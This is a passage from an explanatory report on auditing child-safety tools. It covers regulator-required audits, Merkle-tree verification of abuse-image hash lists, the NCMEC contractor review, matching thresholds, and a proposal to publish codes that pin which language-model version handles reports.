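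The British government has proposed licensing testers to handle illegal material, but the proposal is for checking whether AI models can generate such material, not how well they review reports. The feasibility study notes that few organisations may hold such data even in Britain, and that its interviewees preferred testing on local computers to using cloud services. Respondents to Ofcom's consultation pointed out that any shared test set could misjudge classifiers built for different tasks. For example, a classifier built only to detect sextortion may label a request for abuse images as "benign", which is correct for its own task, but the test would count it as an error.

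Regulators, unlike other auditors, have the legal power to demand records and punish a company for false ones. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. A regulator could require those auditors to sample closed child exploitation reports, which would probably help children more than another pooled accuracy figure.

### Checking a list without seeing it

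Hash lists have their own audit problem, because providers and users have to trust that every entry comes from an abuse image and that nobody has secretly added one from a political cartoon or a leaked document. Two British intelligence officials propose a partial solution in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022).

The system for auditing the list of abuse images relies on a Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, combines the results in pairs and hashes those, and repeats this until one short code remains. Changing any entry changes that code. The child-protection organisations that manage the list publish the code, so anyone can check that every provider has the same version. The system also ties each query to the published code, so a search fails if someone has altered the list. Outside auditors inspect the images to confirm that the published version contains only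 abuse material.

The first two steps need no access to illegal files, but the third does. That raises legal barriers, which governments should be able to overcome fairly easily, according to the paper. NCMEC has already had an outside contractor, Concentrix, review the files behind its list, which shows that an outside check is possible. Concentrix confirmed 99.99% of the files it examined. The review doesn't show which abuse images are missing from the list, and the cryptographic steps are still only a proposal.

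A sound list can also produce bad reports, because the provider chooses how close a match has to be. Amazon's 1.1 million reports came from an over-inclusive threshold, which the published code for the list would not have revealed. Auditors therefore need the matching threshold as well as the code.

The provider of a language model could use the same technique, publishing a code for the model's weights, the policy prompt and the thresholds each time it changed any of them. An auditor who tested one version could then confirm that it was the version reading children's reports, provided the live system recorded the code with every decision.
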